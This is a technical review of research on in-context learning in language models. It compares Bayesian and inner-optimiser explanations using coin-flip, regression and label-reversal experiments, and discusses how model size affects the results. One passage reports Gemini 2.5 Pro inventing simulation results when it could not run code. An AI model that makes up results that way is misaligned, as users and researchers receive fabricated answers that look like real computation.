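The models did worse on other data. When the prompt listed numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated varied too little, though, with a variance of only 0.71. The prompt gave the true variance as 1, and a Bayesian learner's numbers should vary at least that much, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented medical records that listed whether each patient had a fever and a disease.

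These results rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, at least for these models. They are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference. If a model had a 1% chance of lapsing into other behaviour at each flip, it would lapse at least once in 63% of continuations of 100 flips, but in only 22% of continuations of 25. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they gave more weight to the shorter continuations.

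The largest version of GPT-3 mostly passed the tests, while the version with 2.7 billion parameters failed even with short continuations of coin flips. But GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3, and GPT-4 did worse still. Both had been trained to follow requests, a process called instruction tuning, and Falck and colleagues suspect that this made them less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips brought it closer to the Bayesian range, so its size was not the only reason it failed.

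### Learning the bias of a coin

A model that always gave heads a probability of 50% would pass the drift test, so researchers also need to compare a model's predictions with the correct posterior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. Before seeing any flips, every model tested favoured heads. Telling the models the coin's bias had little effect on those without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Actual flips worked better. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to the correct distribution.

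To test how the models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, then 50 flips of one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which weights all flips equally, did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a number γ at each new flip fitted some models' predictions almost perfectly.

Gupta and colleagues call this discount slight and blame most of the remaining error on wrong priors, but their figures suggest that the updating also contributes. The best values of γ ran from 0.31 to 0.91, so all the past flips together never count for more than about 1.4 to 11 new ones. With Llama-3.1-8B's γ of 0.88, the model's estimate for a coin with a fixed 20% chance of heads would typically be off by 10 percentage points, however many flips it saw. Discounting old flips makes sense when the coin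 may change, as it did here, but is a mistake when the flips are exchangeable.

The drift test cannot detect this mistake. Suppose a learner has weighted counts of four heads and two tails, and γ is 0.5. It predicts heads with probability 2/3, then moves to 3/4 after heads or 1/2 after tails. Weighted by the predicted probability of each outcome, these again average 2/3. However, the learner's uncertainty would stop shrinking once its memory was full. Falck and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian learner's should, and discounting may be the reason.

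Gupta and colleagues measured how closely language models approximate Bayesian updating, and they say they do not claim that the models are Bayesian internally. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference to how well models used the coin flips, and the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated effect of size in *BayesBench*. They showed 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but their estimates often went too far towards 0% or 100%, while those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability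 of about 75%, so a model that goes to 95% is as far off as one that stays at 55%. In a second task, the larger models were better at working out which of four types of viewer had produced a list of film ratings, but they were not reliably better at predicting that viewer's next rating.

### Are models Bayesian on average?

Defenders of the Bayesian hypothesis can reply that a model departs from Bayes' theorem for any one ordering of the examples but follows it on average across orderings. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, and measure in bits how much the deviations add to prediction error, which language models are trained to reduce.

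Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 when it sees the examples in one order and 0.7 when it sees them in another. The average of its two predictions matches the Bayesian probability, but its loss per prediction is higher than the Bayesian answer's by 0.029 bits with the first order and 0.033 bits with the second. Chlon and colleagues prove that this extra loss, averaged over orderings, always equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction, here zero, plus a loss due to the order, here 0.031 bits.

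After 256 random binary digits, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. Averaging the predictions over different orderings of the digits cut these gaps to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Without averaging, the predictions were off by about 4 and 3 percentage points on average. By comparison, an ideal learner that has seen 256 flips of a fair coin is uncertain about the coin's bias by only about 3 points.

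After so much data, the Bayesian answer is also nearly the same as the observed frequency, so any learner that predicts from the observed counts would come close to it. The prior matters more after only a few examples, and at that stage the larger model was not closer to the Bayesian answer. After four binary digits, the averaged predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.011 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.019 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible digits instead of two, the differences were 0.116 and 0.132 bits.

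Chlon and colleagues also checked whether a non-Bayesian rule, predicting the raw frequency, would fit the models as well. With little data, the models were much closer to the Bayesian answer. But this is a weak test, because after four heads in a row the raw frequency of tails is zero. The result mainly shows that the models leave some probability for outcomes they have not seen. A regression task provides better evidence. A Bayesian learner is less certain about inputs unlike those in its examples, and the models' uncertainty varied in a similar way, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 across settings. The larger model came closer to the Bayesian predictions with one input variable but not with two.

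One version of the reply has already failed a test by Falck and colleagues. They reshuffled the observed flips for every continuation, so they measured the average drift over orderings, and it did not disappear. This doesn't entirely refute Chlon and colleagues' claim, because the sampled flips always came after the observed ones, and a full average would mix the two. Chlon and colleagues' measure also covers one prediction at a time, and small errors can build up over a long continuation.

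Even if the averaged predictions were exactly right, they would be weak evidence of how a model learns. Averaging over all orderings of the examples removes the effect of order from any learner, including an optimiser that takes one gradient step per example, so only the value of the average can count as evidence for the Bayesian hypothesis. A model answering a single prompt also sees the examples in only one order.

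When Chlon and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers at the start of each example, the effect of order on a Bayesian prediction task fell by a factor of 21. Small transformers they trained without any position information showed no order effect. Much of the sensitivity to order may therefore come from how a transformer marks positions rather than from its learning procedure, which makes order a weaker test of either hypothesis.

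### Learning functions from numbers

To predict coin flips, a model needs to estimate only one number. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole functions. The prompts listed up to 49 input-output pairs and asked for the output for a new input. The researchers drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Some of the functions were smooth and others jagged.

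They compared the models with two reference learners. The first, Gaussian-process regression, gives the exact Bayesian answer if it uses the process that generated the function. The second, a nearest-neighbour rule, copies the output of the most similar example. The errors of Qwen-3 models generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as examples accumulated, and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule.

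Gaussian-process regression and the nearest-neighbour rule are both weaker references than they appear. On functions that vary quickly, the models did better than Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No learner can beat the exact Bayesian answer on average, so either the result was due to chance or the regression did not give that answer exactly. The nearest-neighbour rule is too easy to beat. According to the paper, the functions and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. The rule predicts one noisy value from another, so the variance of its error is at least 0.002. Always answering zero, the average of all the functions, gives an error variance of exactly 0.002. A model could therefore match or beat the nearest-neighbour rule without learning anything about the function.

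Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' priors by finding which Gaussian process made their predictions most probable. This was usually the most jagged one. But the method also picked the jagged process when they applied it to predictions from a learner with a smooth prior, so it doesn't identify the prior reliably. The study therefore measures how closely models approximate one Bayesian learner, but doesn't test whether they follow Bayes' theorem.

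The effect of size varied between model families. Qwen-3 did better with 14 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but did not improve significantly further with 32 billion. Larger Llama models did better, though only the 70-billion-parameter one occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. Size helped slightly in the Gemma family, while a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters did much worse than one with 7 billion.

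### Working out a posterior

Newer models can also write out a calculation before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examined how much this helps. They first checked whether models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone who sells it a bet on each at those prices is sure to profit. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, they found such inconsistencies in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. Inconsistencies were much rarer within one conversation, where Gemma-4-31B had only one in 30.

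They then tested updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, a model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers, and the researchers compared its probabilities with those they got by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own judgements of each answer. In ProteinWorld, the prompt described eight invented classes of protein and gave a prior and the likelihood of each experimental result for each class, so the correct posterior didn't depend on the model's judgement.

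When they had to answer immediately, all five models diverged from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. By the end, they assigned the correct animal or protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian learner that chose its own experiments did. Written reasoning greatly reduced the gap. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, reasoning models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian learner throughout.

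In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the problem needed a simulation, but when it couldn't run one, it made up the results or approximated too crudely. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the Bayesian learner.

These tests compare models with an exact posterior, but success with written reasoning is not evidence for the Bayesian hypothesis of in-context learning, because that hypothesis is about what happens within a forward pass and these models applied Bayes' theorem explicitly. The failures without reasoning are more relevant, but in ProteinWorld they are only indirect evidence, because multiplying stated probabilities is a different problem from recognising a familiar task in a few examples. The Twenty Questions result counts more strongly against the hypothesis, because the models' own judgements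 did not combine as Bayes' theorem requires. Filbry and colleagues did not compare different sizes of the same model, so their results show the effect of reasoning and tools but not of scale.

### A direction for uncertainty

If models do track a posterior, some part of the network should reflect how uncertain they are. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for this in models from six families, including Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek. They had earlier found that small transformers trained on exact Bayesian problems arrange the value vectors in their last layer along a line, ordered by how uncertain the prediction is.

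All of them had a similar main direction. When prompts came from a single subject, such as mathematics, two directions accounted for about 70–95% of the variation between value vectors. Agarwal and colleagues then gave models up to eight words labelled as positive or negative and calculated how uncertain a simple Bayesian learner would be. With more examples, the models' value vectors moved smoothly along the line, and their position correlated strongly with the calculated uncertainty.

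How sharply attention narrowed from layer to layer depended on the architecture. In models with standard attention, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of their spread, fell by up to about 86%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, it fell by only about 5%. The line for uncertainty was still there in that model, so models can represent their uncertainty without this gradual focusing.

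This only resembles Bayesian inference. The last layer must contain what the model needs to produce its probabilities, and a prediction's uncertainty follows directly from those probabilities. An inner optimiser would also become more certain as it fitted more examples. Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction from one layer of Pythia-410M. This destroyed the ordering by uncertainty but did not specifically damage the model's Bayesian-like behaviour. They conclude that the direction reflects uncertainty, but that the calculation does not have to pass through it.

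There is no sign that the structure gets clearer in larger models. On prompts from mixed subjects, the two main directions accounted for about 99% of the variation in Pythia-410M and only about 15% in the much larger Mistral. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Sudden shifts as examples accumulate

Models sometimes ignore the first dozen examples and then change their behaviour within the next few. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their account, examples shift a model's weight from its usual behaviour to the behaviour that the examples show. The log odds in favour of the new behaviour after N examples are

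b + γN^(1−α) + am

where b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α describes how quickly further examples lose force. The last term is for activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations to encourage a behaviour. The number m is the size of that vector, and a is its effect per unit.

With invented values of b = −6.9, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the new behaviour is as follows:

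| Examples | Without steering | With steering that adds 3 to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 16 | 5% | 52% |
| 48 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 96% | 99.8% |

The evidence grows steadily, but the probability changes quickly once the evidence has offset the prior. Steering works like a higher prior, so the change happens after fewer examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of an unusual persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size, and for a task in which the sentiment labels had swapped meanings.

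Predicting the combined effect of examples and steering is a harder test than fitting a learning curve, which several non-Bayesian formulas can do about as well as the Bayesian scaling law. But the formula that matches the models' behaviour only approximates Bayesian learning. An exact Bayesian learner gives equally informative, independent examples equal weight, so α should be zero. With an α of 0.5, a hundred examples count for only ten. The formula also has four fitted numbers and describes average behaviour better than individual answers. An optimiser whose output passes through a softmax could produce a similar curve if its steps built up a score for the new behaviour.

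The sudden shift comes from adding examples, not from enlarging the model. If larger models had a higher b or γ, a similar jump could appear as model size increases, just as it could with a higher prior or efficiency in the Bayesian scaling law. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show whether b or γ rises with model size.

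## How does in-context learning change as language models grow?

### What examples add to GPT-3

The simplest measure of in-context learning is how much a model's score rises when its prompt contains examples. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose faster with model size when the prompt contained several examples than when it contained none. Results vary a great deal between tasks. The table gives scores in per cent, first with no examples and then with 20 to 100 (32 for SuperGLUE).

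| Task | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 0.6 → 4.6 | 2.6 → 27.7 | 3.7 → 37.9 |
| SAT analogies | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| SuperGLUE, eight language-understanding tasks | 40.6 → 50.2 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 64.6 → 64.3 | 78.5 → 79.9 | 81.0 → 82.3 |

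On analogies, examples made the smallest model worse and substantially helped only the largest. On TriviaQA, the gain from examples grew to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters, then shrank to 6.9 points in the largest model. The largest model made fewer mistakes without examples, so it had fewer to correct, but examples also corrected a smaller share of them (19%, against 27% at 13 billion).

Part of the gap is unrelated to learning a task. On Word in Context, one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, random guessing gets half the answers right, yet every version of GPT-3 up to 13 billion parameters scored 0% without examples, presumably because they didn't answer in the required form. Raising the score on this task from 0% to chance adds about six points to the SuperGLUE average.

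The one-shot scores help to separate the two effects. A single example raised the SuperGLUE average by 13.8 points in the smallest model and 10.7 in the largest. Going from one example to 32 then cost the smallest model 4.2 points and gained the largest 4.3. So the whole of the larger model's advantage came from the later examples, which is where one would look for learning. (On running text, by contrast, the benefit of context hardly changes with size, as Olsson and colleagues found.)

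Not all newer models repeat this pattern. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models gained less from examples than open ones did, and attributes this to the proprietary models' stronger priors. The two groups differ in much more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of scale, but it does show that a better model doesn't necessarily gain more from examples.

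*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compares models of about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters from five families that read both images and text, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. Scores generally rose as the number of examples increased to 32, with exceptions on the harder questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 improved with four examples but had got worse again by 16, while the 27-billion-parameter version kept most of its gains. Prompts with 16 or 32 illustrated examples can exceed 100,000 tokens, so the larger model may just handle long prompts better.

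### Random, reversed and arbitrary labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong answers in those examples should hurt its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the examples' labels with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples in most tests. They ran each model in two ways. In one, the model chose the label that was most probable given the text, and in the other, it chose the label that made the text most probable.

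Random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points in nearly all of these 12 set-ups. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When there are two labels, half of the random ones are still right, so labels that are always wrong make a harder test. With labels that were always wrong, GPT-J still kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

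Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the model mainly uses the examples to identify the kind of text and the set of labels, and that it already learned which label goes with which text during pretraining.

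That conclusion depends on the dataset and on the examples. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points to random labels on one set of financial news, and Min and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only six datasets. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) chose the 16 examples most similar to each question rather than 16 random ones. Random labels then lowered scores considerably on almost every dataset they checked. This makes sense if the model partly copies the label of the nearest example, as a vote among similar cases would. The choice of examples could also matter more than model size. On classification, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with similar examples beat a 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX with random ones.

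Reversed labels are a harder test because the model has to override what it learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per label and, in the extreme case, reversed all the labels, so positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%.

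The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. PaLM's lowest score was 31%. Small models changed little, and even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, as if it no longer used the labels' usual meanings but had not switched to the reversed ones.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". This reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. On some easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat chance.

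In the test most similar to the toy regression problems, models saw lists of 16 whole numbers and had to infer which side of a hidden linear threshold a new list fell on. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by at most 9.

Jerry Wei and colleagues describe these abilities as emerging with scale, but their evidence is stronger for some models than for others. They count the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes the claim partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 or Codex. The three versions of PaLM give the clearest comparison because they had the same training data.

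Training after pretraining also affects in-context learning. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance with reversed labels at any size. But it was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and at 8 billion parameters it scored 9.6 points higher.

### Do smaller models follow reversed labels now?

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the reversed-label test on Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used five tasks, 16 examples and 1,000 test questions per dataset, ten times as many test questions as Jerry Wei and colleagues used. Larger models again lost more accuracy as the share of reversed labels grew. The effect was at least as strong in the models without instruction tuning.

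Later results disagree about where the threshold lies, or whether there is a fixed one. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn reversed labels, because words such as "positive" anchor them to the usual meaning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned reversed labels on text-understanding tasks. These included Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters and Zamba2 with 1.2 billion, which don't have the standard transformer design.

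The number of examples in the prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Bigelow and colleagues got models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to follow reversed labels on financial news, but this took substantially more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona. A model that fails with 16 examples per label may succeed with more, so failure at one prompt length doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

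### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished two ways a model might use examples. In task recognition, the model uses the texts and labels to identify a familiar task, then answers from knowledge acquired in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new rule for matching labels to texts.

To measure recognition, they kept the ordinary labels but assigned them at random. To measure learning, they removed all hints about the task from the prompt and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, drawing a new assignment for every prompt. They also ran a normal condition with correct labels. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion), and averaged the scores over 16 classification datasets.

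With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples, and the smallest OPT model about 5. With arbitrary labels, small models' accuracy stayed roughly the same as they saw more examples, but large models' accuracy rose steeply. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. Accuracy rose much more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

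The largest GPT-3 model could learn arbitrary labels, but it could not learn reversed ones in Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible because the arbitrary labels were numbers, which have no strong earlier meaning for the examples to overcome.

The flat line for recognition may hide an improvement. A larger model may be better at recognising the task but also more influenced by the random labels, which would lower its score. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between scores with correct and random labels widened with size, which fits this reading as well as their own.

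Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning are separate inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different attention heads for each. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads more to the question. Induction heads mainly help with recognising which labels are possible. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse where they competed more. In their tests, two small models combined adaptively outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters.

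### Either hypothesis can produce both

Pan and colleagues accept that a model might learn a new mapping by gradient descent, but also that it might match the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which would make "learning" an advanced form of recognition. We therefore can't just assume that recognition is Bayesian inference and learning is an inner optimiser, and conclude that scale brings the optimiser. A simple calculation shows why the label experiments can't decide between the hypotheses.

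A Bayesian learner might start with a probability of 0.999 that the labels on film reviews have their usual meaning and 0.001 that they are reversed. If it judges 90% of reviews correctly, each label that contradicts its judgement multiplies the odds of reversal by 9, and each label that agrees divides them by 9. When all the labels are reversed, the odds become even after about four examples. A learner that judges only 60% of reviews correctly multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 and needs about 85 examples.

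With 32 examples, a large model that interprets reviews well would follow the reversed labels and a small one would not, even though both have the same prior and neither runs an optimiser.

Random labels move the odds up and down equally often. With 16 of them, the less accurate learner can't reach even odds, even if every label happens to contradict it. The more accurate one does so 23% of the time. A Bayesian learner of this kind therefore shows all three patterns: small models ignore random labels, large models suffer from them somewhat, and only large models follow reversed ones. (A learner that also considered the possibility of random labels would be harder to mislead.)

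An inner optimiser can do the same. Let its temporary model have one weight, which multiplies the sentiment of a review (+1 or −1) to give the label (+1 or −1). Pretraining has set the starting weight to 1, the usual meaning. Random labels pull the weight towards 0 but usually leave it positive, so the predictions stay the same, and this looks like recognition. Reversed labels pull it towards −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight after L steps is

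−1 + 2 × 0.9^L

which is 0.06 after six steps and −0.04 after seven. A model with six steps keeps the usual meaning, and a model with seven reverses it. For "foo" and "bar" the starting weight is 0, so a single step is enough to get the sign right. That would explain why arbitrary labels are easier than reversed ones.

The two calculations differ on the effect of adding examples. In the Bayesian learner, more examples make up for poor judgement. The optimiser averages the error over the examples, so 800 reversed labels move the weight no further than eight do, and only more steps help. Bigelow and colleagues' result, where reversal occurred once there were enough examples, fits the Bayesian calculation better, but it doesn't rule out an optimiser that adds up the errors rather than averages them. A better experiment would vary the number of examples and the number of layers independently,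 using models that judge the reviews equally well.

### Covering more features, and more noise

Shi and colleagues propose a different reason why larger models follow their prompts more closely, and they prove it in two simplified cases. The first is a single layer of linear attention trained on regression problems. They measure the layer's size by r, the number of input directions that its key and query matrices can use. The best small layer uses only the r directions in which the inputs vary most, while a larger layer uses more directions.

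When the training prompts are long, the error on a new prompt with M examples is approximately

R + [(r + 1)S + rR + rσ²]/M

S is the part of the answer's variance that comes from the directions the layer covers, R is the part it misses, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. A larger r reduces R but lets in more noise.

For an illustration, let the answers have a variance of 1. A small layer uses two directions, which account for 0.8 of it, and a large layer uses ten directions, which account for all of it. With 100 examples the errors are as follows:

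| Variance of label noise | Small layer | Large layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The large layer is better with clean labels and worse with very noisy ones. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a two-layer model, with size measured by the number of attention heads. In their task, the label is the product of two hidden features, each +1 or −1. If two of eight features are important and the test uses only those two, the small model takes in half as much irrelevant variation as the large one.

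They also inserted an irrelevant sentence into prompts for two Llama 2 models. In the last layer, the 13-billion-parameter model linked the label mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model linked it to both. This matches the theory's prediction, though they compared only two models.

The theory explains sensitivity to noise better than it explains the response to reversed labels. Noise is greatest when half the labels are reversed. When all of them are reversed, the prompt consistently shows the opposite rule. Shi and colleagues' regression tasks are symmetric around zero, so the opposite rule is as common in training as the original, and small and large layers should both follow it. A small language model keeps to the labels' usual meaning because of what it learned about words in pretraining, and the regression theory doesn't include that knowledge.

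The formula also matches real models poorly on short prompts. With 16 clean examples, the error in the illustration is 0.38 for the small layer and 0.69 for the large one, but larger Llama models did better in Shi and colleagues' own tests with 16 correctly labelled examples. The formula describes a single step whose size suits long training prompts, and a real model can evidently do more than that.

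### More training can weaken it

Larger models usually also get more training data, but more training does not always strengthen in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

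To test whether the model was using the context, Singh and colleagues gave it sequences in which two characters were randomly labelled 0 and 1, so only the context could help. Accuracy rose well above chance but later declined, even as the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their models for 50 million.

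Depth made no consistent difference, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. In-context learning declined more slowly with more characters, or when a few characters were common and many were rare, as words are in language. If the character frequencies were too uneven, in-context learning never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether.

Explanations of this fading resemble those for the task-diversity threshold, where extra capacity can also favour memorised tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises one account in which copying from the context is at first more accurate for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate once the model has seen a class often enough. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the early stage as underfitting. In its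 account, the training loss favours memorising throughout, but a rough approximation to the memorising solution happens to look like the general one.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reproduces the fading of in-context learning on handwritten characters, but finds the opposite order in a model trained on sine waves, which first relies on its weights and uses the context only late in training. Longer training therefore does not always shift a model from using context to relying on its weights. Singh and colleagues' models also saw the same 32,000 images over and over. Language models repeat their training data far less, so we should not expect fading on this scale in ordinary pretraining.

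The length of the training texts can also shift the balance. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. At every model size, scores on questions without supporting text peaked when the pieces were about 2,048 tokens long and fell with longer pieces. The researchers attribute this to models storing less in their weights when the surrounding text already supplies the information.

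They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models trained with relevant documents made better use of helpful documents than models trained with irrelevant ones, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. This held across the range of sizes, so training data can make a model follow its prompt more closely, errors included, without any increase in size.

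## How many of the new abilities of larger models depend on in-context learning?

The inner-optimiser and Bayesian hypotheses both describe how a model uses its prompt, so they can explain a new ability only if it depends on what the model learns from the prompt. Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued in 2024 that nearly all new abilities do. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, covers 22 tasks and four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon).

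Sheng Lu and colleagues separated the effect of model size from the effects of examples in the prompt and of instruction tuning, which earlier comparisons of large and small models had often mixed. According to Berti and colleagues' account of the study, models without examples in the prompt scored only slightly above random guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The two exceptions were a set of questions about Hindu mythology, which require memory, and a grammar test with made-up words, which requires knowledge of how language is built but not reasoning. Sheng Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language account for the supposedly emergent abilities.

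They also accepted correct answers that were worded differently from the expected one, so strict marking doesn't explain the low scores. But a model that responds to a question by writing another question would still fail, even if it had learned the answer.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the co-authors, goes further. He argues that in-context learning gets stronger predictably with scale, so it isn't emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, and its growth gives no reason to expect other, unpredictable abilities such as planning or deception. But a mechanism that improves smoothly can have abrupt effects on particular tasks. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a steady rise in efficiency was enough to make the score on a four-shot test climb steeply, so someone who forecast the efficiency perfectly could still be surprised by the score.

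### Depending on examples and growing because of them

Suppose a model answers correctly only if it understands what the prompt asks for and can also do it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the task, with examples | 90% | 95% |
| Can do the task once it understands it | 10% | 85% |
| *Score with examples* | *9%* | *81%* |
| Understands the task, without examples | 10% | 10% |
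| *Score without examples* | *1%* | *8.5%* |

Without examples, both models score near the minimum, so the ability depends on in-context learning. But with examples, the large model scores nine times as high as the small one, and better use of the examples accounts for a factor of only 1.06. The rest comes from the large model being better at the task. Sheng Lu and colleagues' experiment removes the examples, so it shows that large models need them, but it can't show that large models do better because they learn more from the examples, which is what an inner optimiser would have to explain.

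GPT-3's arithmetic seems to be a new ability that doesn't depend on in-context learning, because the largest model did better without examples than every smaller model did with them. This assumes that interpreting a question given without examples doesn't count as in-context learning. If it did, every ability tested with a prompt would depend on in-context learning, and no experiment could show otherwise.

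Instruction-tuned models are harder to explain this way, because they solve many of these tasks without examples. The claim covers them only if instruction tuning lets an instruction trigger the same mechanism that examples would. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych tested something close to this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Then they compared each tuned model's scores without examples to its untuned original's scores with examples.

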